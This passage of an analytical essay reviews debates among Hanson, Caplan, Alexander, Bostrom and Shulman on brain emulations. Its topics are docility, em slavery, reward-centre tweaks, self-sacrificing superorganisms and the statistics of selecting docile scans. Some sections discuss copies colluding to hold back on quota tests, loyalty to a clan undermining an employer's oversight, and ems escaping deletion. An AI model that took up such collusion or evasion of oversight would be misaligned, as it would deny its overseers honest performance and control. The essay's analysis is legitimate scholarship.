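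The company may not need other volunteers for long. In 1994 Hanson wrote that if scanning were expensive, or if computers were cheap enough for the earliest uploads to run very fast, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. Anyone who held those scans would have little reason to worry about deterring the next volunteer. The first few dozen people could demand good terms, but they would have to rely on others to enforce those terms after they died.

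A court could enforce the contract for longer, provided the law stayed the same. Hanson admits that he can't offer much assurance about future attitudes to slavery. He also concedes that if the law allows slavery and somebody enslaves even one productive em, copies of that em could fill a whole slave sector. One broken promise could then undo a great many that other people kept. If 200 companies hold scans, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking its word, the chance that at least one will do so is

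$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

While slavery remains illegal, the offender has to hide its slaves, which limits what they can do for customers. If the law changes, the offender can sell their labour openly.

Ines's copies would resist, and the company would have to coerce them or give up. But copies of a docile pharmacist with the same contract would probably start work when told to. Consent therefore protects stubborn people better than docile ones, and a buyer who intended to break the contract would prefer docile scans.

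Hanson says the volunteers' expectations matter far less than which arrangements employers find efficient, because anyone who has one suitable em can copy it. He thinks most jobs are too complex for "full control", his term for an arrangement in which an owner holds the rights over a worker's pain, actions and income. He accepts that full control would probably be more efficient in some jobs.

He also points out that ems could avoid one of the old routes into slavery. In hard times, people sometimes sold themselves or their children to avoid starving, but an em who can't afford to run at its usual speed can run more slowly and stay free. He found little emphasis on docility in scholarly writing on choosing employees or slaves. But his survey of slavery was quick, and *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen 2016) called some of its statements simply wrong.

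### Five random pages

Caplan and Hanson also disagree about how much of the book depends on docility. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asked Caplan to compare him with tenured social science professors given the same task of forecasting life in an em economy from simple, widely accepted theories. On Econlib, Caplan put him at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts.

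Hanson couldn't see how most of the details depended on whether ems were robot-like, at least within the usual range of human variation. For example, easy copying would still push wages down, and employers could train a few ems and copy them many times. Ems with faster minds would notice longer delays when talking to someone across a city.

Another of his examples depends more on temperament. He expects employers to often use "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. Many people would refuse to make a copy that had to end within hours. In 1994 Hanson expected selection to favour those who saw this as not much worse than forgetting a party because they had drunk too much. This attitude is different from docility, though a docile em might accept the arrangement without sharing it.

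Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages to settle how much their dispute mattered. Caplan limited the choice to the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, which make up three of the book's six sections, and a random number generator gave him pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. He commented on 23 quotations from those pages in *Hanson's Predictions*. He wrote that he didn't quite know how to score the result, but was now inclined to call Hanson "only 80% wrong".

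Hanson did his own count on Overcoming Bias. He set aside four quotations: one where they differed over the word "participate", one that Caplan said he couldn't judge, and two that Hanson thought Caplan had misread. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted seven and disputed 12, which made Hanson 63 per cent wrong. The 12 disagreements fall into five groups:

| Subject | Quotations | Caplan's main reason for disagreeing |
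|---|---|---|
| Ems' feelings, clans, identities and excuses | 6 | Ems would be robot-like |
| Product variety and humans' share of wealth | 2 | Humans would be very rich and ems would own nothing |
| The growth of em cities | 2 | Virtual beings have little reason to live close together |
| Where innovation comes from | 1 | Copies of a few people would be too alike |
| Theft, assault and disease | 1 | Ems could suffer from computer viruses |

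By this count, half of the disagreements come from the premise that ems are robot-like. Without them, Hanson says, Caplan would score him as only 31 per cent wrong. (Six out of 19 is nearer 32.)

Neither man's percentage is very reliable. Caplan accepted three of the seven passages with the words "Very vague, but ok". Leaving those three out gives 12 disagreements in 16, or 75 per cent, close to Caplan's own figure.

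The premise also affects more than six of Caplan's verdicts. He relies on robot-like ems in ten of his 23 comments, and in two of them the premise counts in Hanson's favour. For instance, he accepts the passage about humans living as comfortable retirees only because he expects ems to be docile. If ems had ordinary temperaments, he would reject it, and Hanson would then be wrong about seven of the 19, or 37 per cent.

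The six disagreements that Hanson attributes to the premise all come from pages 241 and 304, where he discusses life in clans, so one more or one fewer page on that subject could have changed the total considerably. The exercise still shows roughly which forecasts the premise threatens. If Caplan is right about docility, much of what Hanson says about ems' loyalties and sense of identity is wrong, while his forecasts about cities and computer security mostly face other objections. The exercise doesn't show whether ems would be docile, because Caplan assumed they would be when he marked the pages.

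### Free workers or slaves

In *The Age of Em Won't Happen*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2016) enjoyed Hanson's book but couldn't find a consistent answer to whether ems are free. Hanson sometimes seems to suggest that ems could tell if someone had enslaved them and would refuse to cooperate, so the economy would settle into something like a free market. At other times he seems to suggest that his forecasts come out much the same whether ems are slaves or not.

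Hanson answered part of this when he told Caplan that he had been careful not to claim that ems wouldn't be slaves, and had suggested only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. A forecaster can consistently say that he doesn't know whether ems will be free and that many of his forecasts hold either way, as a forecast about traffic congestion may well do.

A forecast about ems' character has to consider who keeps the money they earn, because that affects which sort of person competition favours. If ems keep their earnings, clans that invest well will grow, and ambitious people will supply more and more of the workforce. If owners keep the earnings, they also decide whom to copy, and an em devoted to her own clan's wealth is a nuisance to them. The refusal that Farrell describes also requires ems who are willing to refuse. Hanson expects ems to stay free partly because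 they would resist slavery, but his evidence that they would resist comes from people who are already free.

Farrell also doubts that competition finds the most efficient arrangement as quickly as Hanson assumes. In real markets, he says, politics and people's preference for others like themselves do at least as much to make organizations alike as the discovery of what works best. If he is right, em employers might keep copying docile people because managers like obedient subordinates, even in jobs where stubborn people would produce more. He contrasts Hanson's future with Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, in which the techniques people use to create emulated minds also let them reshape and break those minds, resulting in a vast hierarchy of exploitation.

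Competition from free ems might correct such a mistake. McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's five steps, asked what would stop ems from starting their own companies and becoming wealthy before humans could react. If those companies hired independent-minded ems and did better work, they would take customers from firms full of docile ems. The owners in Caplan's scenario would be safe from such rivals only if no country let ems own a company, or if nobody scanned a person who wanted to start one.

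## Alexander, Bostrom and Shulman: selection would not stop at docility

Caplan and Hanson argue mostly about which people employers would choose to scan. Competition would continue after that choice, though, and three other writers think it would go on changing ems, so that a docile workforce would only be temporary. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who described brain emulation with Sandberg in 2008, fear that competition would remove everything in a mind that isn't economically useful. Carl Shulman, an independent scholar when he wrote on the subject, argues that it would favour ems who are willing to die for other copies of themselves.

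### Nothing but the task

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's account of how an em economy would work. His main worry about it, in *Book Review* (2016), concerns mental tweaks. He compares the people who would make them to someone who knows no web programming but can still work out how to change a page's background colour.

Many tweaks would resemble psychiatric drugs but be stronger, because they could act on one small region of an em's brain and the em would have no body in which to cause side effects. Research would also be faster. Invasive experiments on human brains are difficult today, and most are illegal. With ems, experimenters could run a controlled trial on thousands of copies of one person and reload any copy that died.

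Hanson suggests that ems might suppress their sexuality, which takes up time and attention, perhaps with a switch they control themselves. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already has this effect, and he expects ems to have the tweak about ten minutes after the em era begins. He adds two more tweaks, one of which is a permanent stimulant. Drugs such as Adderall help people focus on their work, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health, which hardly matter if the worker has no body and the employer has a backup. If an em who drafts contracts started to wonder about philosophy, her employer could increase her dose instead of deleting her.

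The other tweak gives somebody control of the brain's reward centres, which make an experience feel good. People can already stimulate these directly, which is called wireheading, but it takes expensive surgery, while in an em it would take only a line of code. Alexander thinks a worker whose boss controlled these centres would be worse off than a slave. If she were also given the stimulant, she might never think about anything except her present task, or want to.

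This differs from docility, because a docile clerk sets his own wishes aside when given an order, whereas Alexander's worker has no other wishes left. The tweaks could also make docile scans less valuable, since an employer with enough control over the reward centres could start with Ines, the pharmacist who refuses to release a dangerous dose, and make her enjoy releasing it. The stimulant alone wouldn't do that, and a more focused Ines might check doses even more carefully. The reward switch has a weakness too, because an employer can reward only what he notices. If Ines's pleasure depended on how many prescriptions she filled, she would fill more of them, including the dangerous ones.

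Selection still matters in Alexander's argument, because somebody has to accept the tweaks. Hanson already expects that if 99 per cent of people were horrified by some practice, the em economy would copy the 1 per cent who don't mind it. Docile people would presumably be among the easiest to persuade, so an employer who chose them for their obedience might also end up with people who would let him alter them.

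Alexander thinks this process ends in what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, though he is not sure he has read Land correctly. In his example, a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the workers with robots and the inventor and chief executive with algorithms, and each change raises its profits. Eventually it sells batteries only for trucks that supply other companies like itself. Such an economy could grow forever without benefiting anyone. Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between that and an em economy that makes full use of tweaks.

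### What competition might remove

Bostrom (2004) had already made a more general argument of this kind in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He disputes the belief that evolution, having produced minds and culture, will go on producing things we value. He describes two possible futures in which competition makes life more complex but removes what makes it worth having, though he doesn't claim that the future will turn out badly.

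In one of them, everyone works all the time. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship for their own sake, and the tendencies behind these pleasures helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help an upload. Intense, repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal of some measure of output might succeed instead. This scenario requires no tweaks. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would upload, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if doing so let them multiply. A few such people would be enough, because their copies would eventually outnumber everyone else's.

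The other future requires far more knowledge of the brain. Neuroscientists learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts instead of knowing arithmetic herself. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to run her life according to her goals. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The result might be a rich and highly organized society in which nobody feels anything. Nobody in it would be docile either, because only a person who could have refused can be called docile.

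Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those who remain conscious and keep up interests of this kind. They might lose by running out of resources and dying out, or by surviving as an ever smaller share of the population. Suppose two groups of ems start out equal in size. The group that keeps some leisure grows by 1 per cent a week, and the group that gives it up grows by 2 per cent. After ten years, the first group has grown about 177-fold but makes up only 0.6 per cent of all ems. Bostrom would count even this as a disaster, because the others would have taken resources that could have supported better lives.

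He considers whether play and humour might survive as forms of display, as the peacock's tail has. A display works because it is hard to fake, so it is evidence of health or wealth. But much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads can reproduce without sex. An employer would also learn more from an auditor who can inspect a mind directly than from a display of humour. Some of the displays that survived might be ones nobody values, such as macho posturing.

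Taxes and subsidies could favour eudaemonic agents, but a country that adopted them would fall behind countries that pursued only output. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. This might be a world government, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code.

### Breaks, daydreams and office politics

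In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply on his own blog, Hanson says Alexander has too little respect for the way human minds work. He argues that our mental habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to throw them out. He gives four examples. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. Mind-wandering helps people find hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics. Love and sex help form and maintain those relationships.

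All four examples concern tweaks. They give an employer reasons not to remove something that nearly every candidate for scanning already has, but they are little help in predicting which candidate he would choose. Hanson makes a separate point about selection, using Alexander himself as the example. Alexander has a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson says an em economy would want many copies of him "pretty much just as he is", and doubts that he would get more done if drugs made him forget sex and daydream less. Alexander is a good example of a productive person who isn't especially docile, but he is weaker evidence about who would be best at processing insurance forms.

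Alexander explains how an employer could get the benefit of breaks without giving them to most ems. The employer saves a copy of a surgeon after one good night's sleep and starts that copy the next morning. When it tires, the employer lets it finish the operation in progress, deletes it and starts the rested copy again. Holidays could work the same way. One em takes a holiday every day, and each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of her that work for 24 hours and then end. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday, but 99.9 per cent of the ems in the company are at work.

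According to figures Alexander quotes from Hanson's book, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, and rest restores about 1 per cent a minute. An em who works for an hour therefore averages 97 per cent of her best. She then needs six minutes' rest, which lowers her average over the 66 minutes to 88 per cent. An employer who instead replaces her with a fresh copy every hour keeps the 97 per cent average and gets a tenth more work from the same computing. So even if Hanson is right that rest is essential, employers might let only a few ems rest and copy the others from them.

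Office politics is a poor defence for another reason. It helps a worker win promotion over her colleagues, but the firm may gain nothing from it. If an owner decides whom to copy by measuring output, skill at politics might not earn an em any extra copies. Hanson's point about wandering minds is stronger, because employers want workers to notice mistakes that nobody told them to look for.

A reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that even a small efficiency gain could make a tweak spread. If researchers found a change that let one em do the same work with 10 per cent less processing, its copies could take over an industry, and the researchers could charge 5 per cent of the copies' wages for the licence. To rule this out, Hanson would have to show that daydreaming is worth keeping in every job. Alexander would only have to show that it isn't in some jobs, though he would need a great many such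 jobs to conclude that the economy would have no recognizable people left.

Hanson limits his claim to the early em era, so it is compatible with Bostrom's suspicion that minds like ours may be the best arrangement only for a brain made of neurons, which nobody can take apart and rewire. Tweaks that copy a drug's effects could arrive early, but trading in separate modules would need knowledge that emulation doesn't provide. Hanson and Alexander also disagree about whether a life devoted entirely to work has any value.

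### Ems who don't mind ending

Shulman first approached the subject in a 2008 post about what happens when a slightly better model comes along and the old ems can no longer pay for their hardware. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations* summarizes the worry that the old ems won't like this and, if they are smarter, faster and more united than humans, could be very dangerous.

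Two years later, Shulman asked what would follow if some ems didn't object. His *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The abstract of a seminar he gave in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Oxford Martin School, 2010), compares such groups to social insects and to the cells of a body.

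Shulman's argument begins with the economics of copying ems. People work much better at some times than at others, depending on how tired, bored or distracted they are. An em's owner can save it at regular intervals and find out when it worked best. For each short task, the owner can start a copy from that moment and delete it when the task is done, which frees the computer for the next one. If a job takes longer to learn, the owner can save the em again after it has studied the material and use copies of that version for the separate parts. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

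That seems plausible. Hanson expects ems to work twelve hours a day, so an employer who ran only rested copies would double output per hour of computing even if their concentration didn't improve. Any further gain would have to come from ems working at their best instead of their average, and from no longer needing breaks.

Shulman thinks the gains from training could matter more, because they accumulate. Hanson's employer picks the best of many trainees, but a superorganism could repeat the process round after round with thousands or millions of copies, deleting all but the best each time. It could do the same with changes that mimic drugs, surgery or different genes. Most of those experiments would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so running many of them would be practical only if the failures were deleted. Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted, whereas an em that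 cares mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

### Reasons to accept deletion

Shulman's argument doesn't depend on why an em accepts deletion, and some people's views about identity would be enough. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity with a later person. On that view, a copy made last night may carry on everything that matters. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers who considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. He notes that this is only indirect evidence, because the question concerned a person's own successor. An em facing deletion would be ending while a sister copy continued.

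Other people might believe that deletion is death and still accept it. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who would die for her country, and might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Someone who cares only about results might accept being replaced by whichever em would do more good. Shulman expects the best candidates for scanning to combine productivity with suitable values and suitable views about identity.

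None of these people needs to be docile. Ines might agree to let the hospital reset her every evening because she is sure that tomorrow's copy will be her and that the patients need a rested pharmacist. She and every copy of her would still refuse to release the dose. A docile person might also accept deletion, because she carries out orders even when they harm her. An employer who wants short-lived workers can therefore choose between very different temperaments, and he would be wrong to assume that an em who is calm about ending will do whatever he says.

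Training could strengthen the willingness, and Shulman explains why even a fairly selfish em would want that for her descendants. Suppose that A cares only about her future selves and makes two copies, whom she cares about equally. If each copy cares only about herself, they may fight over resources that A wanted them to share. A would therefore prefer copies who care about each other as much as she cares about them.

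### How a superorganism could win

Copies made from one saved state are also easier to trust, because they all begin with the same loyalties and a group has to examine that state only once. It can give copies exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly. Copies would normally diverge as they had different experiences, but members of a superorganism can agree to end after a limited time, before their values have changed much. The group then has as many workers as it wants with the same stable motives, and they can cooperate without a court to enforce their agreements.

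Suppose that an ordinary em produces one unit of work a day, which sells for *p*, and that a superorganism's member produces 1 + *g* units on the same hardware. Competition pushes the daily rent of the hardware, *h*, upwards. Members can pay their way and ordinary ems can't whenever

$$p < h \le (1+g)\,p.$$

If *p* is 100 and *g* is 10 per cent, a rent of 105 is enough to put the ordinary ems out of business. They have no savings, because wages have already fallen to the cost of running an em. Shulman therefore expects even a modest advantage to let superorganisms of some sort take over an unregulated market.

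He adds that superorganisms would have an advantage in licensing. Whoever improves an em must recover the cost of the research, but if the improved em copies itself freely, wages fall until they leave little to cover that cost. Patents would help, though the temptation to pirate ems would be greater than for any software today. The members of a superorganism could agree to make fewer copies to keep the price up.

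A government might forbid all this, but it would have to compete with governments that didn't. Shulman thinks that em economies might double within weeks. If two countries started with equal economies, and the permissive country's doubled every four weeks while the strict country's doubled every five, the permissive one's would be about six times as large after a year. The permissive country might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, but the attacker would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary ems would dread a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its dead with new copies and would regard their deaths as no worse than the deletions of a normal working day.

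### A police force of copies

Shulman thinks that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create. Someone could copy one saved state billions of times to staff an army, a civil service and a police force, and replace each copy regularly before its opinions changed. There might be one such officer for each of the other residents. A government like that could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but it could also run a permanent totalitarian state.

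The same methods might let rivals trust each other. Two countries that distrust each other but want to limit a dangerous technology could send joint inspection teams, made up of copies from each side's ruling group. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code anyone could check, watch the same sensor feeds, and have separate ways of raising the alarm. They could send only short public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them. The countries would reset the teams regularly so that neither could use what its inspectors had seen to plan an attack.

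Shulman thinks this would be worthwhile because the alternative might be worse. With every group living close to subsistence, each would have to accept any change that raised output, even if it also raised the risk of madness or altered the ems' values. He shares Bostrom's fear that after enough such changes the population would have no value by its predecessors' standards. He suggests shaping the earliest ems through careful selection, testing and upbringing, in the hope that benevolent ones will form the superorganisms that win.

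### Hanson's answer to Shulman

Hanson begins his 2011 reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, by arguing that both evolution and human organizations achieve a lot of shared loyalty in small groups, such as teams, but much less in large ones, such as nations. This is fair evidence about groups of different people, but weaker evidence about groups of copies. Shulman's comparison with the body also poses a problem for Hanson's argument, because the trillions of cells in a person descend from a single cell and mostly do sacrifice themselves for the whole.

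He then argues that shared values are not enough for coordination and not always necessary for it. A thousand copies of Ines may all want the patients to recover and still order the same medicine a thousand times. He also doubts that values are stored in the mind like a small file that can be installed anywhere. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

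Resetting avoids that problem because it restores the whole mind, but Hanson thinks it would greatly reduce innovation. Ems who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine that learning in one mind. Suppose a single all-purpose em scores 80 at each of ten jobs, while ten specialized copies each score 100 at their own job. A group that insists on one version gives up a fifth of its possible output. Shulman allows a group to save new versions as ems learn, so it could keep all ten specialists. But each specialist's loyalties would have had more time to change from the original's, and the group would have to test it again.

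Hanson's point about testing for loyalty is less convincing. He argues that genetic and cultural evolution have long favoured loyal team members, so making us even more loyal would reduce something else, such as mental agility. But competing interests also limited how loyal people evolved to be, since members of human teams each have their own children. Copies who regard each other as themselves would have much less to compete about. More loyalty may reduce agility, but Hanson gives no direct evidence that it would.

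His best objection is that most of Shulman's gains don't require devotion. Under ordinary property rights, farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers often replaced them. An em can do better than a farmer because it can agree to the terms of its life before it is copied. It accepts certain resources at the start and agrees to end when it can't pay to continue. Ems would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, so applying the same rules within a clan would take little extra effort.

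But an em who agreed by contract to live for only an hour may feel differently after 55 minutes, and someone has to prevent her from using the last five to escape. Hanson admits that competition would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, though he thinks this requires much less than loyal devotion to a superorganism. He and Shulman therefore both expect selection for ems who are calm about ending, but they disagree about how much else would be selected for.

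Hanson says that even if shared values are worthwhile, organizations of ems would grow somewhat larger than today's, and that Shulman hasn't shown they would span a whole civilization. Hanson later conceded that copies of one intensively trained em will find it easier to share values, and so will coordinate a bit better.

### Compliant at work, loyal elsewhere

Hanson's concession is enough to cause trouble for an employer. Suppose an insurance company hires ten thousand copies of a claims assessor called Tomas. They do what managers tell them, accept a reset every evening and never argue. Their clan, which holds the scan and collects the wages, has also placed copies of Tomas with the firm that audits the insurer. The insurer then asks its assessors to report any mistakes the auditors have made. It can infer very little about what they will do from ten years of obedience, because they have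 followed orders that were bad for themselves but have never been given one that was bad for the clan's other copies.

The clan may even have picked Tomas for his obedience. A reader of *Shulman On Superorgs* observed that shared values alone wouldn't produce a superorganism, since members who all put the individual first would share a value but gain nothing from it. Members would have to put the group's needs, as defined by its chain of command, above their own lives. This is close to docility, except that they would put the clan's orders before anyone else's.

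An employer who holds the scan is better placed. He can use Shulman's methods, stage a conflict between the company and the clan, and copy only people who side with the company. He could also look for people who care little about their copies. But those people would be less likely to accept deletion for a copy's sake, so he would have to rely on their obedience or their views about identity to get them to accept it.

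Clan loyalty also interferes with the test that Caplan's scenario depends on, in which a few dozen copies work under threat of death to set the quota for all the others. A copy who cares about the others knows that her result will decide how hard millions of them have to work. If she also accepts being deleted, a trait that makes ems cheap to run, the threat of death gives her little reason to do her best. The copies needn't conspire to hold back, since each can guess that the others will think as she does. The owner could still threaten them with pain or hide the fact that he is testing them.

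Resetting the ems every evening wouldn't fix this. It would prevent a long conspiracy, because no copy would remember yesterday's plans, but it would also restore the original loyalty each morning. An employer could hire from several clans and have each check the others' work, which would protect him as long as they didn't collude. He would then have to find, test and train several scans instead of one. Divided loyalty would also matter to everyone else, since Caplan expects docile ems to keep humans in charge.

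## What selecting for docility costs in ability

An employer who agreed with Caplan, Hanson and Shulman would want to scan someone docile, highly productive and calm about ending. Few people are outstanding in even one of these ways, so the employer would usually have to accept less of one trait to get enough of another, even if docility did not make people worse at their jobs.

Suppose a company ranks 1,000 volunteers for scanning by their skill at bookkeeping. If it cares only about skill, it scans the first person on the list. If it also requires a degree of docility found in one person in 44, and docility is unrelated to skill, it will on average have to go down to the 44th name to find someone docile enough.

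With a few assumptions, one can work out how much ability an employer gives up by moving down the list.

### An illustration

The calculation uses three ideas from statistics. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from the average. If a trait follows the normal, bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two traits go together. If the correlation between docility and ability is 0, you can't predict someone's ability from her docility. If it is −0.3, people one standard deviation more docile than average are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations less able. A selection threshold is the lowest score an employer will accept.

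This example assumes that ability and docility are both normally distributed, and that the employer's threshold for docility is 2 standard deviations above the average. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured docility this way.

Let *Q(z)* be the share of people who are more than *z* standard deviations above the average. In a pool of *N* people, the best person will be at roughly the level that only one of them is expected to exceed:

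$$N \times Q(z) = 1$$

The most able of 8 billion people has a *z* of about 6.3. The docility threshold, which 2.275 per cent of people pass, leaves 182 million. If docility and ability are uncorrelated, these people are as able on average as everyone else, and the most able of them has a *z* of about 5.7, the level that one person in 182 million exceeds.

With a correlation of −0.3, the people who pass are also less able on average. Their average docility is 2.37, so their average ability is −0.3 × 2.37, or −0.71. Their abilities also vary slightly less than other people's, with a standard deviation of about 0.96, because they are all similarly docile. The best of them is therefore at about

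$$-0.71 + 0.96 \times 5.71 \approx 4.8.$$

The same steps work for 1,000 volunteers, of whom about 23 pass. The table also includes a pool of 100,000, which might be everyone in a skilled trade.

| Size of pool | Best ability with no docility threshold | With the threshold, traits uncorrelated | With the threshold, correlation −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 6.3 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
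| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

If the traits are uncorrelated, requiring docility lowers ability by 0.6 standard deviations in the largest pool (8 billion people) and by 1.4 in the smallest (1,000), a difference of about 0.8. The correlation of −0.3 increases the loss by about another 0.8 in either pool. How much ability an employer gives up for docility therefore depends on how many people he can choose from, as well as on whether docile people are less able.

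The size of the pool matters because the normal curve thins out increasingly fast toward its tail. At 6.3 standard deviations, raising the bar by another tenth of a standard deviation cuts the number of people who clear it almost in half, but at 3.1 it cuts the number by less than a third. An employer hiring near the top of a huge pool can therefore find many more candidates by lowering the bar slightly, while one hiring from a small pool has to lower it further for the same proportional gain.

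### What the loss is worth

To compare this loss of ability with other costs, an owner has to put a value on ability. Suppose a worker of average ability produces 100 a day, and each standard deviation adds 20. The best of 8 billion people then produces 226. If docility and ability are uncorrelated, the best docile person produces 214, or 5 per cent less. Among 1,000 volunteers, the figures are 162 and 134, a loss of 17 per cent. With the correlation of −0.3, the loss among the volunteers is 27 per cent.

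An owner can weigh this loss against the savings on coercion that Caplan expects. If coercion would use up 10 per cent of what a defiant slave produces, an owner choosing from 8 billion people would take the docile scan in the uncorrelated case, while one choosing from 1,000 would take the defiant scan. If docile ems compete with free ems whose wages have fallen almost to the cost of their hardware, even a 5 per cent loss could put the docile ems out of work.

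### Who is in the pool

No employer will have 8 billion candidates, because many people are infants and few of the rest will volunteer as long as scanning kills the person scanned. The first employers may have a pool closer to 1,000. A harmless scanner could make it much larger.

Volunteers would also differ from the general public. Docile people might be more likely to accept poor terms. If volunteers were on average one standard deviation more docile than everyone else, about 159 out of 1,000 would pass the same threshold, and the best ability among them would be 2.5 instead of 1.7. Hanson's high earners, who can demand good terms, might well be less docile than average. If they were one standard deviation less docile, only one or two out of 1,000 would pass, and the employer would have to accept whatever ability they had.

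Each further requirement shrinks the pool. Caplan's robot-like workers, for instance, would have to be humble and devoted to their work as well as docile. If an employer set three unrelated requirements, each of which one person in 44 could meet, about 94,000 of the 8 billion would qualify, and the best of them would have an ability of about 4.3. Among 1,000 volunteers, probably nobody would qualify. Employers lose less ability when the requirements tend to go together. If nearly everyone who is docile is also humble, requiring humility too rules out hardly anyone.

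### Where the arithmetic may be wrong

The least certain assumption is the shape of the curve. Many traits look roughly normal among ordinary people, but nobody knows whether ability still follows the normal curve at 6 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve predicts that about eight people in the world would score that high or higher. The correlation between docility and ability could also be different at that extreme.

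The conclusion about pool size depends on this. Output at the very top might instead follow a power law, as the highest incomes roughly do. For example, each time the level of output doubled, the number of people who could reach it might fall to an eighth. A requirement that one person in 44 meets would then reduce the best available output by about 72 per cent, and the reduction would be the same whether the employer started with a million people or a billion.

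Employers would also measure docility imperfectly. Even if their test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true docility, which would be very good for a personality test, only 43 per cent of the people who scored more than 2 standard deviations above the mean would really be that docile. Raising the pass mark to 3 standard deviations would help, but only about 11 million of the 8 billion people would pass, and the most able of them would be 5.2 standard deviations above the mean in ability. An employer might do better to keep the lower mark and watch how copies of each candidate behave.

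Measurement error also affects selection for ability. The person with the best score out of 8 billion probably had some luck. If scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true ability, a score 6.3 standard deviations above the mean implies a true ability only about 5 standard deviations above it. Repeated tests on copies would reduce this error, but only if the copies tried their hardest.

### Different scans for different jobs

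The calculation also treats ability as one quantity and assumes that more is always better, which isn't true in many jobs. Once a bookkeeper gets every entry right, being cleverer adds little, so an employer could insist on great docility and lose almost nothing. In drug research, by contrast, a scientist at 6.3 might find a compound that one at 5.7 would miss, and the company that found it first might take the whole market.

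An employer who needs both kinds of worker can use different scans. He could copy a docile bookkeeper a million times and a stubborn chemist a hundred times, and give the chemists docile assistants. Each extra scan requires another search and more training, so this makes sense only for jobs that need enough copies, or matter enough, to justify the expense. A company that needs only six translators might use copies of the bookkeeper and accept mediocre translations.

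Specialization also makes the pools smaller. Out of 8 billion people, perhaps 100,000 have practised a particular trade long enough to be worth copying. In the table, selecting for docility lowers ability by 1.0 standard deviations in a pool of that size, compared with 0.6 in the largest pool. The employer could instead choose a gifted, docile outsider from a much larger pool and spread the cost of training her over all her copies.

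If employers behave like this, the most docile ems will be more common in jobs that almost any competent person could do well enough than in jobs where a small advantage in ability is worth a lot of money. This outcome fits Caplan's milder claim, that a large majority of ems would have little human personality, better than it fits the idea of a uniformly docile workforce.

### What breeding can do that copying can't

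If employers could breed ems the way farmers breed animals, as Caplan's comparison suggests, they could eventually own workers more docile than anyone now alive. The best-known experiment on breeding animals for tameness shows how much tamer than the original animals their descendants can become.

The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the experiment in 1959 at an institute in Novosibirsk, with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how the team chose which foxes to breed. When each pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. In the years before Trut wrote, no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females were tame enough to breed. The team didn't train the foxes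 and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any change in the population would come from breeding.

Trut recalls in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that at first most of the foxes were extremely aggressive and others cowered at the back of their cages. A few stayed calm, but even these seemed only to tolerate people. In the sixth generation, some pups whined for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. These pups, which Trut's team called the elite, made up 2 per cent of that generation, 18 per cent of the tenth and 35 per cent of the twentieth. By 1999 the elite were 70 to 80 per cent of the population. Trut reports that even the foxes in the lowest class, which fled from experimenters or bit them when handled, were tamer than the calmest ordinary farm foxes.

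Someone who could copy foxes in 1959 might have filled a farm with animals that sat quietly in their cages, without waiting to breed them. But none would have run up to lick his hand. The foxes in the 1999 population were all outside the range he could have chosen from.

A standard formula in genetics explains the difference. If breeders choose parents who exceed the average by *S*, and *h*² is the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes, the next generation's average rises by

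$$R = h^2 S.$$

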